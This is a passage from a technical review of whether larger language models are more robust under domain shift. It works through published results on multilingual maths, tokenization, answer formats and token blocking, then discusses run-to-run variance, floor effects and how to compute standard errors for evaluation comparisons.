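The larger Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS models lost much less than the smaller ones, while the larger Gemma 2 model lost slightly more. For Gemma 3, the larger models' higher English scores can account for their smaller losses. The change in log-odds is 2.8 at 4B, 2.6 at 12B and 2.8 at 27B, so the three models lie close to a single line of slope 1 and have no effective robustness relative to it.

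The GPT-OSS result is harder to attribute to a difference in ability, because both sizes solved about 96% of the English problems. The larger one scored 20 points higher in the low-resource languages, so it is more robust on any of the usual measures. English scores this close to the maximum could still mask a difference in ability.

Across families, model size predicts very little about robustness. Four models in the table scored between 95% and 97% in English, but in the low-resource languages GPT-OSS 120B reached 69%, Gemma 3 27B 57%, GPT-OSS 20B 49%, and Llama 3 70B, the second largest of the four, only 31%. Qwen 3.5 27B scored twice as high as the older and slightly larger Qwen 3 32B. With 248 problems per language, a score near 50% in one language is uncertain by about 6 points either way, but these gaps are several times larger and are between averages over five languages. Differences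 in training data are the most likely explanation, given how much the pretraining corpus mattered in Mayilvahanan and colleagues' experiments.

### Unusual tokens and answer formats

Splitting text into unusual tokens is another input perturbation. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* also tested it on MLQA, a set of reading questions in several languages, where larger Qwen3 models had smaller relative losses.

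| Qwen3 model | Ordinary score | Relative loss | Loss in points | Increase in distance from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 47.6 | 14.65% | 7.0 | 13% |
| 8B | 58.1 | 12.00% | 7.0 | 17% |
| 14B | 65.3 | 10.84% | 7.1 | 20% |

All three models lost about 7 points. The relative loss fell only because the larger models started from higher scores, and the larger models did worse when the loss is measured against the distance from a perfect score. The earlier maths results are better evidence for an effect of size because the models' ordinary scores were nearly equal. The same is true of the results on a multilingual set of science questions, where the 8B and 14B models both scored about 78%, and the 8B model lost 6.7 points while the 14B model lost 5.6. Each result averages five random ways of cutting the text and has no error bars, so it is hard to know whether a one-point difference is more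 than noise.

Model family again mattered more than size. Across six tests, Llama 3.1 8B lost an average of 24% of its score, while Qwen3 8B lost an average of 11%. On the maths problems, the largest difference between Qwen3 sizes was about 5 percentage points.

In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote multiple-choice questions as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, with three wordings of each. A model counted as solving a question in a given format if it answered at least two of the three wordings correctly. Among questions that a model solved in at least one format, the share it solved in all four rose from 15.8% for GLM4 9B to 28.9% for GLM4 32B, and from 10.0% for Llama 3.1 8B to 20.7% for the 70B version.

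Fine-tuning the two smaller models on all four formats raised their shares to 21.3% and 14.9%. These gains were a little under half of those that came with the larger models. Additional multiple-choice training raised GLM4 9B's multiple-choice accuracy from 47.7% to 53.2%, but among questions the model solved in at least one format, the share it solved in all four fell slightly, from 15.8% to 14.8%.

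### Blocking a model's preferred words

Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding-Level Taboo*, interfere with a model's output and leave its input unchanged. Whenever the model is about to begin a new word, their procedure blocks its first choice, so it has to continue with its second. Stronger settings block up to eight choices. This is not a domain shift, and models rarely face it in ordinary use. They measure retention, the share of normally solved problems that a model still solves under blocking. The table gives retention on school maths problems at the mildest setting for Qwen2.5 base models, which are pretrained but not further trained to follow instructions.

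| Parameters | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | 6% | 11% | 23% | 8% | 52% | 59% | 39% |

Retention mostly rises with size, but it falls at 7B and again at 72B. Kamijo and colleagues tested the 32B and 72B models on 100 problems each and counted only those the model normally solved. Even with samples this small, the choice of problems would not easily produce the 20-point gap between the two models. A gap also appeared when the answers were sampled at random, with retention over three seeds of 53% for the 32B model and 38% for the 72B one. The versions trained to follow instructions showed a smaller drop, from 93% to 85%.

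The dip may therefore be real for these two models as tested, but its cause is unclear. Kamijo and colleagues ran both in a compressed form that stores each parameter in about 4 bits. In their tests of smaller models, compression usually changed accuracy by a few points, but it reduced the accuracy of the instruction-trained Qwen2.5 14B from 62% to 44%. They did not repeat the 32B and 72B tests without compression, so compression could have affected one of these models more than the other.

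Retention also tests each model only on the problems it normally solves, which may be just the easiest ones for a small model but include harder ones for a large model. Normal accuracy varied about tenfold across the models, and Kamijo and colleagues themselves warn that this makes retention incomparable across model sizes.

### When a low starting score looks like robustness

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers, called probes, to distinguish true statements from false ones using a language model's internal activations. They then perturbed the inputs with typos, stray punctuation, odd word order or translation, and trained and tested the probes again. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. They measured robustness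 by how steeply AUC fell as the altered text became less predictable to the language model. They left one model out of a size comparison because its AUC was too low to begin with.

On unaltered statements, the AUC was 0.94, 0.96 and 0.98 for Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, but only 0.59 for the 1-billion-parameter model. The smallest model's AUC could therefore fall by only 0.09 before reaching chance, while the largest model's could fall by 0.48. Because of this floor effect, the smallest model's small drop can't be used to judge its robustness.

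Haller and colleagues still list the excluded model in an appendix. On statements made from MMLU exam questions, the slopes were −0.47 for the 1B model, −1.30 for 3B, −1.76 for 8B and −5.30 for 70B. Taken at face value, these slopes make the smallest model by far the most robust. But a low starting score does not always flatten the slope. On a set of simple factual statements, the 1B model's slope was steeper than those of the 3B and 8B models.

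The effect of size remained unclear after excluding that model. With the neural-network probe, the slope on simple statements was −1.53 ± 0.34 for the 70B model and −0.43 ± 0.07 for the 8B model, so the largest model did worst. When Haller and colleagues instead prompted the models to judge the statements, larger Llama models were slightly more robust. The two sizes of OLMo-2, a family whose training is openly documented, did not differ clearly, with slopes of −0.68 ± 0.15 at 7B and −0.62 ± 0.20 at 13B.

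A floor effect also helps explain why Gemma 3's drop on the altered maths problems stayed at 17 points, an average that combines two opposite trends.

| Gemma 3 model | High-resource, original → altered | Drop | Low-resource, original → altered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 77.7 → 52.6 | 25.1 | 25.8 → 15.6 | 10.2 |
| 12B | 87.7 → 66.9 | 20.8 | 49.1 → 35.4 | 13.7 |
| 27B | 89.4 → 70.8 | 18.6 | 57.4 → 41.6 | 15.8 |

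Larger models lost less accuracy in the high-resource languages, where all three models started well above zero, but more in the low-resource languages, where the smallest model had little accuracy to lose. In Twi, the 4B model solved only 4.4% of the original problems, so its drop could not exceed 4.4 points. Looking only at the high-resource languages avoids this floor effect without discarding a model. Even there, log-odds fell by 1.1 for the 4B model and about 1.3 for the other two, so the larger models' smaller drops in accuracy follow from their higher starting scores.

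When a model scores near chance, its measured loss of accuracy can even be negative. In the tokenization experiment, Qwen3 4B often failed to follow the instructions for multiple-choice questions. It scored 25.9% on one such test with ordinary tokens and about 33% with unusual ones, but this increase isn't good evidence that the unusual tokens helped it.

Guessing can also make a small model look less robust than it is. In the answer-format test by Liu and colleagues, a model that guesses at random will pass the true-or-false format on about half the questions. Those questions then count as solved in at least one format, although the model will rarely solve them in the other three. A small model probably has more questions that it solves in one format only by luck, which lowers the share it solves in all four, even if its knowledge carries over well.

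### What else differs between the sizes

A difference between two released sizes can have several causes, even when neither model scores near a floor. Some developers, unlike Pythia's, may train a larger model on more tokens or distil a small model from a large one, as with DistilBERT. Models that share a family name may also have been trained differently. For example, the 1B and 3B models that Haller and colleagues used come from Llama 3.2, while the 8B and 70B models come from Llama 3.1.

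Most released models also go through post-training, which teaches a pretrained model to follow instructions and give useful answers. Post-training can considerably change the apparent effect of size. Under Kamijo and colleagues' mildest blocking, Llama 3.1 base models kept 14% of their normal accuracy at 8B and 36% at 70B, a difference of 22 points. The post-trained models kept 16% and 75%, a difference of 59 points.

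The test setup also affects the results. GPT-OSS 20B's score dropped 14.0 points on maths problems with new numbers and an irrelevant sentence, but only 9.6 points when the prompt included eight solved problems. GPT-OSS 120B dropped 7.7 points without any solved problems. Adding solved problems therefore reduced the smaller model's drop by about 70% as much as switching to the larger model did. Comparisons between families have a further problem, because Xu and colleagues could switch off reasoning before an answer in several other models but could only minimize it in GPT-OSS.

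Test questions that leaked into the training data can bias the measured drop in score in either direction. If a large model has memorized more of the original questions than a small one, its starting score is inflated and the drop looks too large. The drop looks too small if the model has memorized questions from the supposedly unfamiliar domain.

Each released size also usually comes from one training run. Asking more questions or sampling more answers measures that model more precisely, but doesn't show how another run of the same recipe would have turned out. All three sampling seeds in the blocking test used the same trained 72B model, so they cannot show whether a model from a second training run would have the same dip.

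For a company choosing among the released models, it matters little whether a model's advantage comes from parameters, data or post-training. If the company needs to solve maths problems in Swahili, GPT-OSS 120B is the better choice, scoring 84.7% on the original problems against 74.6% for GPT-OSS 20B. If it works with restaurant reviews, it would need a test on restaurant reviews, since maths problems with changed numbers are a poor substitute.

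The same results support only a weak claim about size. On the altered maths problems and in the low-resource languages, the larger GPT-OSS model lost less performance than the smaller one, while the larger Gemma 2 model lost more than its smaller counterpart. Either something other than size caused at least one of these differences, or the effect of size depends on the training recipe. A developer therefore cannot tell from these families whether a larger version of its own model would be more or less robust.

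## Repeated training runs and how far their results under shift vary

Researchers can measure how much scores vary between training runs by repeating a recipe with new seeds. They usually report the standard deviation of the scores, which is roughly how far a typical run's score is from the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of runs lie within one standard deviation of the average and 95% within two.

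Single-run comparisons of model sizes are less reliable if runs vary more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, or if large models vary more than small ones. Repeated runs of a language model and of an image classifier varied more on unfamiliar data. The evidence on whether large models vary more is mixed, and the result seems to depend on the training recipe and on which stages of training the experimenters repeated.

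### One hundred fine-tunings of BERT Base

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned one pretrained BERT Base model 100 times on MultiNLI, a sentence-inference dataset. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and in the starting weights of the classifier, a small output layer that chooses the label.

On new MultiNLI pairs, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, any two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. All 100 models got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 test pairs right and the same 526 wrong.

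McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a dataset built to detect shortcuts such as assuming that one sentence follows from another whenever it uses the same words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor" use the same words, but the second doesn't follow from the first. On pairs with subject and object swapped in this way, where guessing would give 50%, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points.

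HANS tests two other shortcuts. A model may assume that a sentence implies any unbroken sequence of its words, or any complete grammatical unit within it, such as a clause. Each shortcut gives the right answer on some sentence pairs and the wrong answer on others.

| Shortcut | Accuracy where it works | Accuracy where it fails | Mean where it fails | Standard deviation where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
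| Same words | 93–98% | 5–55% | 28% | 12 points |
| Unbroken sequence | 98–100% | 1–14% | 5% | 2 points |
| Grammatical unit | 96–100% | 3–24% | 13% | 4 points |

Scores in five of these six categories were fairly stable, largely because nearly all the models relied on the shortcuts. They scored close to 100% where a shortcut works and close to zero where it fails. For example, no model scored above 4% on pairs such as "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers". HANS divides its categories into 30 subcategories, and the standard deviation was 12 points or more in only about five of them. In those subcategories, only some of the models had partly learned not to rely on the shortcuts.

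The same models tended to do well on several kinds of pairs. The category in which the same-words shortcut fails has five subcategories, with standard deviations across models of 17, 18, 14, 15 and 1 points. The standard deviation of their average would be about 6 points if models' scores in the different subcategories were uncorrelated, and 13 if they were perfectly correlated. It was 12, so averaging over these subcategories hardly reduced the effect of the seed.

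HANS is an extreme shift. Its makers chose sentences for which a misleading cue gives the wrong answer, so it is more like Sagawa and colleagues' rare groups than a move from film reviews to restaurant reviews. An ordinary change of domain probably contains fewer such cases and would produce a smaller spread between runs. However, all 100 models started from the same pretrained weights, and McCoy and colleagues suspected that repeating the pretraining would increase the variation.

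McCoy and colleagues attribute the variation to the many solutions that fit the training data about equally well. A model that relies on matching words and one that uses some grammar can have nearly the same loss on MultiNLI, so the starting weights and data order decide which one training produces. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification. McCoy and colleagues suggest using training data that cover more grammatical constructions, or models with a stronger built-in preference for some solutions. Adding parameters alone would leave the training data just as ambiguous.

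### Runs that split into two groups

McCoy and colleagues also describe earlier experiments on artificial tasks whose results varied even more. Weber and colleagues (2018) trained 50 models to replace symbols in a sequence. All of them scored above 99% on familiar sequences, but their scores on one set of unfamiliar sequences ranged from nearly 0% to over 90%. Liška and colleagues (2018) trained 5,000 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time. Most failed to combine what they had learned in new ways, but a few were good at it.

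In a third experiment, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) trained 100 copies of each of six kinds of network on sentences that fitted two different rules. For some kinds, the copies always learned the same rule, while for others, some copies strongly preferred one rule and some the other.

An average and a standard deviation describe such results poorly. Suppose a share p of runs learns the right rule and scores H under shift, while the rest score L. Then

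mean = L + p(H − L)

standard deviation = (H − L)√(p(1 − p))

With H = 90% and L = 10%, the results are as follows.

| Share of successful runs | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 24 points |
| 50% | 50% | 40 points |
| 90% | 82% | 24 points |

A single run would score either 10% or 90%, and if half the runs succeed, both scores are 40 points from the mean. If larger models succeed more often, the spread of scores across runs would first rise with size and then fall. With one run each, models of two neighbouring sizes could then score 80 points apart or the same, even if similar shares of runs succeed at both sizes.

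### Variation that comes from the test set

Some of the spread between runs doesn't reflect any difference in their quality. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained an image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Average accuracy on the 10,000 test images was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points.

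Jordan then split the test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half scored only 0.02 points above average on the second. Those runs had been lucky with particular images and were hardly any better at classifying new ones.

The luck in a run's accuracy comes from images that some runs classify correctly and others don't. For instance, 36.2% of runs were right about one test image and 60.7% about another. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of runs would be right about both, and the actual figure was 21.83%. So whether a run gets one such image right is nearly independent of whether it gets another right. Over 10,000 images, these chance differences mostly cancel, but they still leave a small difference in accuracy between runs.

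Jordan derives a formula that separates this effect from real differences between runs. On average over possible test sets,

V_test = (1 − 1/n)V_true + v/n

where V_test is the variance (the squared standard deviation) of test accuracy between runs, n is the number of test examples, and V_true is the variance that would remain on an unlimited test set from the same distribution. If q is the share of runs that get an example right, v is the average of q(1 − q) over all examples. The second term shrinks as the test set grows, but the first does not. With many runs, a researcher can estimate V_test and v and solve for V_true. For CIFAR-10, this gives an underlying standard deviation of only 0.033 points.

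For tasks with two possible labels, v can be estimated more simply as half the average error rate, provided the runs are calibrated as a group. For example, among reviews that 30% of runs call favourable, 30% must actually be favourable. A company with 1,000 labelled film reviews and models that are 90% accurate should then see a standard deviation in accuracy of about 0.7 points across runs, even if all its runs are equally good.

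This estimate may fail under domain shift. On the HANS pairs with subject and object swapped, the second sentence never follows from the first, but most runs answered that it does, so the runs were badly calibrated on these pairs. The exact formula still applies, and it rules out chance from the test set as the main cause of the spread in the HANS results. The term v/n can't exceed 0.25/n, so equally good runs could have a standard deviation of 17 points only on a test with fewer than ten pairs.

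The underlying spread also depends on the training recipe. In Jordan's CIFAR-10 models, it rose from 0.033 points with 64 epochs of training to 0.52 points with 4. Doubling the best learning rate raised the underlying variance about fivefold, although the standard deviation on the test set rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points. A recipe that undertrains one model size, or trains it at too high a learning rate, could therefore make runs at that size less consistent as well as less accurate on average.

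### Image classifiers under shift

To see whether shift increases the underlying spread, Jordan trained 1,000 copies of an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet and tested them on five sets of images.

| Test set | Relation to the training images | Underlying standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | Same distribution | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet-V2 | New images meant to match ImageNet | 0.071 points |
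| ObjectNet | Shifted | 0.179 points |
| ImageNet-R | Shifted, with many drawings | 0.181 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Shifted, sketches | 0.257 points |

The standard deviation was about 7.6 times as large on sketches as on the ordinary validation images. The calculation removes variation due to the finite test sets, so their different sizes don't explain the increase.

Jordan does not know why shift has this effect, but the result fits a theory by Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2024). They analysed a simple classifier and found that, without pretraining, its behaviour on inputs unlike any in the training data depends heavily on its starting weights. Training does little to determine how the classifier treats such inputs, so different runs treat them differently. Pretraining gives all runs a common starting point and might reduce this variation. However, McCoy and colleagues' models shared their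 pretrained weights and still varied widely on HANS.

The spread on ImageNet-Sketch was small in absolute terms. Jordan estimates that a group of 50 runs would typically contain two that differ by more than a point. The HANS scores for swapped subjects and objects differed by as much as 66 points. The spread for a language model that moves between ordinary domains could plausibly fall anywhere between these two, so neither experiment gives an error margin for film and restaurant reviews.

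Jordan also tested whether a run that does well under one shift does well under another. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R both contain many drawings, and scores on one accounted for 14% of the variance in scores on the other (R² = 0.14). Scores on ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet were essentially unrelated (R² = 0.001).

Averaging over many datasets, as Rosa and colleagues did when they compared rerankers on 18 search datasets, protects better against a lucky run when luck on one dataset is unrelated to luck on another. If that is true of search, as it was of sketches and ObjectNet, the same model is unlikely to have been lucky on all 18, but it could easily have been if luck is shared between datasets, as it was across the HANS subcategories.

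Ordinary ImageNet accuracy also predicted accuracy under shift poorly, with every R² below 0.01. This is probably mostly because the ordinary scores were noisy. Their observed standard deviation was 0.118 points, but real differences between runs had a standard deviation of only 0.034 points, so the scores contained little information about which run was better.

### BERT Base and BERT Large on a small dataset

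The clearest sign that large models vary more comes from another experiment by Jordan, who fine-tuned BERT Base and BERT Large 1,000 times each on MRPC. This dataset has 3,668 training pairs and 1,725 test pairs of sentences, and the model decides whether the two sentences in each pair mean the same thing. The last column below shows the test spread that remains after removing the underlying spread, calculated from the formula above.

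| Model | Standard deviation on the test set | Underlying standard deviation | Part due to the finite test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 0.80 points | 0.21 points | 0.77 points |
| BERT Large | 2.24 points | 2.08 points | 0.83 points |

The finite test set added about the same amount of variation to both models' test accuracies, but the underlying standard deviation across runs was about ten times as large for BERT Large as for BERT Base. BERT Base's runs were almost equally good, while the test accuracies of BERT Large's runs could be more than 15 points apart.

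This also affects studies that train a model several times and keep the best run. The 15% of BERT Base runs with the best validation scores were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. Choosing among BERT Large runs brings a real improvement, because a good validation score more often indicates a better model. Taking the best of several runs at each size therefore favours the larger model. The result may suit someone who plans to choose a model that way, but it overstates how well an average BERT Large run performs.

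Better fine-tuning settings may remove much of this instability. Jordan reports three remedies from Mosbach and colleagues (2020):

- Start with a low learning rate and raise it gradually, a procedure called warm-up.
- Train for longer at a lower learning rate.
- Use bias correction in Adam, a common optimizer. Adam keeps running averages that start at zero, and the correction keeps those zeros from distorting the first updates.

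Jordan's runs lasted only three epochs and started at the highest learning rate, apparently without warm-up. The 2.08 points therefore come from training BERT Large with a recipe that has a known weakness, and they don't show that larger models must be less stable.

This kind of instability could explain BERT Large's two low OOD scores on Hendrycks and colleagues' sentence-similarity task. The MRPC experiment can't show whether it does, because it measured variation only on in-distribution data.

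### Fifty models at each of five sizes

A much larger dataset shows a different relationship between model size and variation. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) pretrained five sizes of BERT, from the 4-layer Mini to the 24-layer Large. They pretrained each size ten times and fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on each task, which gave 50 models per size and task. They chose the batch size and learning rate separately for each size and task.

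To save computation, they pretrained on shorter texts than BERT's original developers did. Their Base and Large models scored about 3 points lower on MultiNLI than the originals, but larger models still did better on average. The table shows their MultiNLI results. The last two columns give the share of test pairs on which two models of the same size gave different answers.

| Size | Standard deviation of accuracy | Different answers, same pretrained model | Different answers, different pretrained models |
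|---|---|---|---|
| Mini | 0.2 points | 7.2% | 10.7% |
| Small | 0.3 points | 7.2% | 10.7% |
| Medium | 0.3 points | 8.0% | 10.7% |
| Base | 0.2 points | 8.5% | 10.6% |
| Large | 0.2 points | 8.6% | 10.1% |

Accuracy varied by about the same small amount at every size. Much of this variation probably comes from the finite test set. Zhong and colleagues' variance estimates give v = 0.050 for Large and 0.053 for Mini. If the scores come from the roughly 10,000 pairs of the original development set, Jordan's formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.23 points even for equally good models.

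BERT Large was therefore about as consistent across runs as much smaller models on MultiNLI, although it was very inconsistent on MRPC. The MultiNLI training set had about 350,000 examples, nearly a hundred times as many as MRPC. Zhong and colleagues' fine-tuning runs had at least 21,000 parameter updates, while Jordan's had about 700. The greater consistency with more updates fits Mosbach and colleagues' advice to train for longer, but the two experiments also differed in task, pretraining and tuning, so comparing them can't show what caused it.

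With so many models, Zhong and colleagues could also test whether larger models are better on every example. Comparing just one model of each size would be misleading, because models of the same size also differ from each other. One BERT Large model did worse than one BERT Base model on 4.5% of pairs and better on 7%. But two BERT Base models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed also disagreed on about 8%.

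They therefore compared how often models of each size got each pair right. They first combined the five fine-tuned versions of every pretrained model, because versions with the same pretraining aren't independent. On 4.22% of pairs, BERT Large was right at least 40 percentage points less often than BERT Mini.

Some of those gaps arise by chance. To estimate how many, Zhong and colleagues split the models into two groups, each with half of the large models and half of the small ones. Any difference between these groups must be due to chance, and a gap of 40 points appeared on only 0.35% of pairs. Subtracting this share leaves about 4% of pairs on which BERT Large is truly worse. The method counts only large gaps, so this is a lower bound. Across MultiNLI, SST-2 and a dataset of paired questions, the lower bounds were 1% to 4%, while overall accuracy rose by 2 to 10 points from Mini to Large.

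Wrong labels explain part of this. When the first author checked MultiNLI pairs on which Large did far worse than Mini, 66% of the labels were clearly correct, compared with 86% in a control group. Mini was still better on some correctly labelled pairs, but Zhong and colleagues found no interpretable pattern in them.

Domain shift would reduce BERT Large's average advantage over BERT Mini if the new domain contained many more examples of the kind that Large gets wrong and Mini gets right. A company can't tell whether its own target domain contains more of these examples without knowing what they have in common.

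Zhong and colleagues also ran their MultiNLI models on HANS and other unfamiliar datasets, but their main results concern familiar data. They released the predictions of their models, 50 at each of five sizes. Researchers could use these predictions to test whether the spread of results under shift grows or shrinks with model size, which they can't do with the experiments by McCoy and colleagues or Jordan.

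### Repeated pretraining

Some instability already appears during pretraining. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine new pretraining runs to the original one at each of five Pythia sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), making ten runs per size. Each new seed changed the starting weights, the order of the documents and how they were packed into training sequences. The texts and the other settings stayed the same.

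Final accuracy was generally similar among models of the same size, except in two of the 50 runs. Both were 410-million-parameter models whose final scores were more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. They were also the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss.

Two unstable runs at the largest size are weak evidence that instability grows with scale. If the two unstable runs were distributed at random among the 50, both would be at the largest size only about 4% of the time. But two unstable runs at the smallest size would have been just as striking, and a training recipe can work less well at one size than at another.

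The outliers suggest that a developer who has trained each size once can check a comparison by looking for spikes in the training loss and treating any model that had them with suspicion. Van der Wal and colleagues also found unusual changes in the parameters long before the two runs' scores fell. But they could not use these changes as an early warning, because reliable predictions of final performance required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

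Runs with similar average scores again gave different answers. On two sets of science questions, agreement between runs of the same model size settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5. Kappa is 1 when two models always give the same answer and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

These runs don't show whether variation under domain shift depends on model size. Van der Wal and colleagues tested general knowledge and language skills but didn't compare a familiar domain with an unfamiliar one. Models of every size performed at chance on four of the eight accuracy tests, so consistent scores on those tests don't measure how stable the models' learning was. To find outliers on the other four, they rescaled the scores separately within each size, which removes any difference in spread between sizes.

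Van der Wal and colleagues also list earlier sets of repeated pretraining runs, including MultiBERTs, with 25 runs of BERT Base, and ten GPT-2 runs by Karamcheti and colleagues (2021), with 124 or 355 million parameters. Madaan and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models on 210 billion tokens each. None of these sets has models between 410 million and 7 billion parameters or above 7 billion. The 7-billion-parameter runs are all the same size, so they can't show on their own how the spread changes as models grow.

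### Repeating all of training or only the last part

Full repeats are rare at large sizes partly because pretraining takes so much computation. On an eight-core processor, Zhong and colleagues needed about 3,840 hours for 50 pretraining runs (about 77 hours each) and about 1,200 hours for 750 fine-tuning runs (about 1.6 hours each).

Repeating only the last part of training takes less compute but misses differences that arise earlier. Jordan showed this with image classifiers by multiplying a single starting weight by 1.001. After 128 epochs, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with completely different seeds. When Jordan made the small change later in training, the final networks disagreed less. Runs that branch off near the end of pretraining would therefore probably understate how much complete runs differ.

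Repeating the pretraining as well as the fine-tuning can reverse the apparent effect of size. When Zhong and colleagues repeated only the fine-tuning, two BERT Large models gave different answers on 8.6% of MultiNLI pairs and two BERT Mini models on 7.2%, so the larger model looked less consistent. When the pretraining differed too, the figures were 10.1% for Large and 10.7% for Mini. A company that downloads one pretrained model and fine-tunes it faces only the variation from fine-tuning, but a claim about model size in general also has to account for the variation from pretraining.

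## The error in a comparison of two single runs

Suppose the company with the film reviews fine-tunes a small and a large model once each, labels 2,000 restaurant reviews, and tests both models on those and on 2,000 film reviews. The small model scores 88% on film reviews and 80% on restaurant reviews, and the large one scores 90% and 84%. Accuracy drops by 8 points for the small model and by 6 for the large one, so the large model looks 2 points more robust.

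These scores could support a claim about the two trained models, that this large model loses less accuracy on restaurant reviews than this small one. They could also support a claim about the recipe, that training at the larger size generally produces models that lose less. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) calls these claims about an artifact and about a procedure. An unlucky choice of test reviews can mislead the company about either claim. The training seed adds error only to the claim about the recipe, because a company using the two models it already has doesn't need to know how another run would have turned out.

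### Error from a finite test set

The 2,000 restaurant reviews are a sample of all the restaurant reviews the model might have to classify, and another sample would give a slightly different score. The standard error is the standard deviation of the score over such samples. For independent items with answers that are either right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

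SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of items. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score.

The difference between the two drops combines four scores:

Δ = (a_S − b_S) − (a_L − b_L)

where a and b are again ID and OOD accuracy, and S and L stand for the small and the large model. Subtracting scores does not subtract their errors. If the four errors are independent, their variances add up.

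| Score | Accuracy | Standard error | Variance (squared points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, film reviews | 88% | 0.73 points | 0.53 |
| Small model, restaurant reviews | 80% | 0.89 points | 0.80 |
| Large model, film reviews | 90% | 0.67 points | 0.45 |
| Large model, restaurant reviews | 84% | 0.82 points | 0.67 |
| Difference between the drops | 2 points | 1.57 points | 2.45 |

The 95% interval for the difference between the drops runs from −1.1 to 5.1 points. Because it includes zero, these tests can't establish that the two trained models differ in robustness, even before considering the training seed. They do show that the large model does better on restaurant reviews, where its advantage is 4 points with a standard error of 1.2, giving an interval from 1.6 to 6.4.

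### Both models tested on the same items

The calculation above treats the two models' scores on the same test as independent. In practice both models usually classify the same reviews, so an unusually easy sample raises both scores and the effect partly cancels. Let u be the share of items that only the large model gets right, and w the share that only the small one gets right. The large model's gain is u − w, and its standard error is

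SE = √((u + w − (u − w)²)/n)

Zhong and colleagues compared one BERT Large model with one BERT Base model. Only the Large model was right on 7% of the test pairs, and only the Base model was right on 4.5%. With about 10,000 test pairs, the Large model's 2.5-point gain in accuracy has a standard error of only 0.34 points.

For the company, suppose u and w are 6% and 4% on film reviews, and 10% and 6% on restaurant reviews. The standard errors of the two gains are then 0.71 and 0.89 points, down from 0.99 and 1.21. Δ is the gain on restaurant reviews minus the gain on film reviews, so its standard error is √(0.71² + 0.89²), or 1.14 points. The interval for Δ narrows to −0.2 to 4.2 points. Pairing can't remove the rest of the error, because the film test and the restaurant test contain different reviews.

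Readers of a published table seldom have the answers to individual items, but they can approximate the paired standard error of a difference by the ordinary standard error of one model's score. Wang (2025) arrived at this rule of thumb in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* by comparing more than 100,000 pairs of models. For the two gains here, it gives roughly 0.7 and 0.9 points, about the same as the errors calculated from the assumed values of u and w.

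The rule follows from a simple distribution of question difficulty that fits Wang's data well. Under that distribution, half the variance in a model's results comes from differences in question difficulty and half from chance in the answers. The same questions are hard for two similar models, so the variance from difficulty cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The variance of the difference is then the sum of the two models' variances from chance, which equals the variance of a single score. The rule should work less well when different questions are hard for the two models.

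Miller also gives a formula for the number of items a test needs. In the paired example, each test would need about 5,100 reviews to detect a true 2-point difference between the drops 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level. Without pairing, each would need about 9,600. Both figures assume that the training seed has no effect.

### Items that come in groups

These formulas assume that the items are independent. Many tests ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage tends to get several of them wrong. Miller calls such groups clusters and adds the covariances between items in the same cluster to the variance. For clusters of equal size m, in which results correlate by r, this multiplies the variance by about

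1 + (m − 1)r

Miller computed the error both ways for Anthropic models on three tests.

| Test | Items | Clusters | Error ignoring clusters | Error with clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

Clustering tripled the error on DROP, one of the datasets on which Awadalla and colleagues measured OOD scores, so DROP's 9,622 questions give about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. Clustering made little difference on RACE-H, a reading test with only three or four questions per cluster.

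If the company's 2,000 restaurant reviews covered 200 restaurants with ten reviews each, and the differences between the models had a correlation of 0.1 among reviews of the same restaurant, the variance of the gain on restaurant reviews would be 1.9 times as large. The paired error of Δ would rise from 1.14 to 1.42 points.

Clusters can also reduce the error of a drop. MGSM contains the same maths problems in several languages, so each problem forms a cluster. A hard problem lowers the score in every language, which makes an average over languages less certain than it would be with the same number of unrelated items. But the drop from English to Swahili compares a model's results on the same problems, so the difficulty common to both versions of a problem cancels out. The drops in Xu and colleagues' language comparison are therefore probably more precise than they would be if the scores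 were independent.

### Noise from sampled answers

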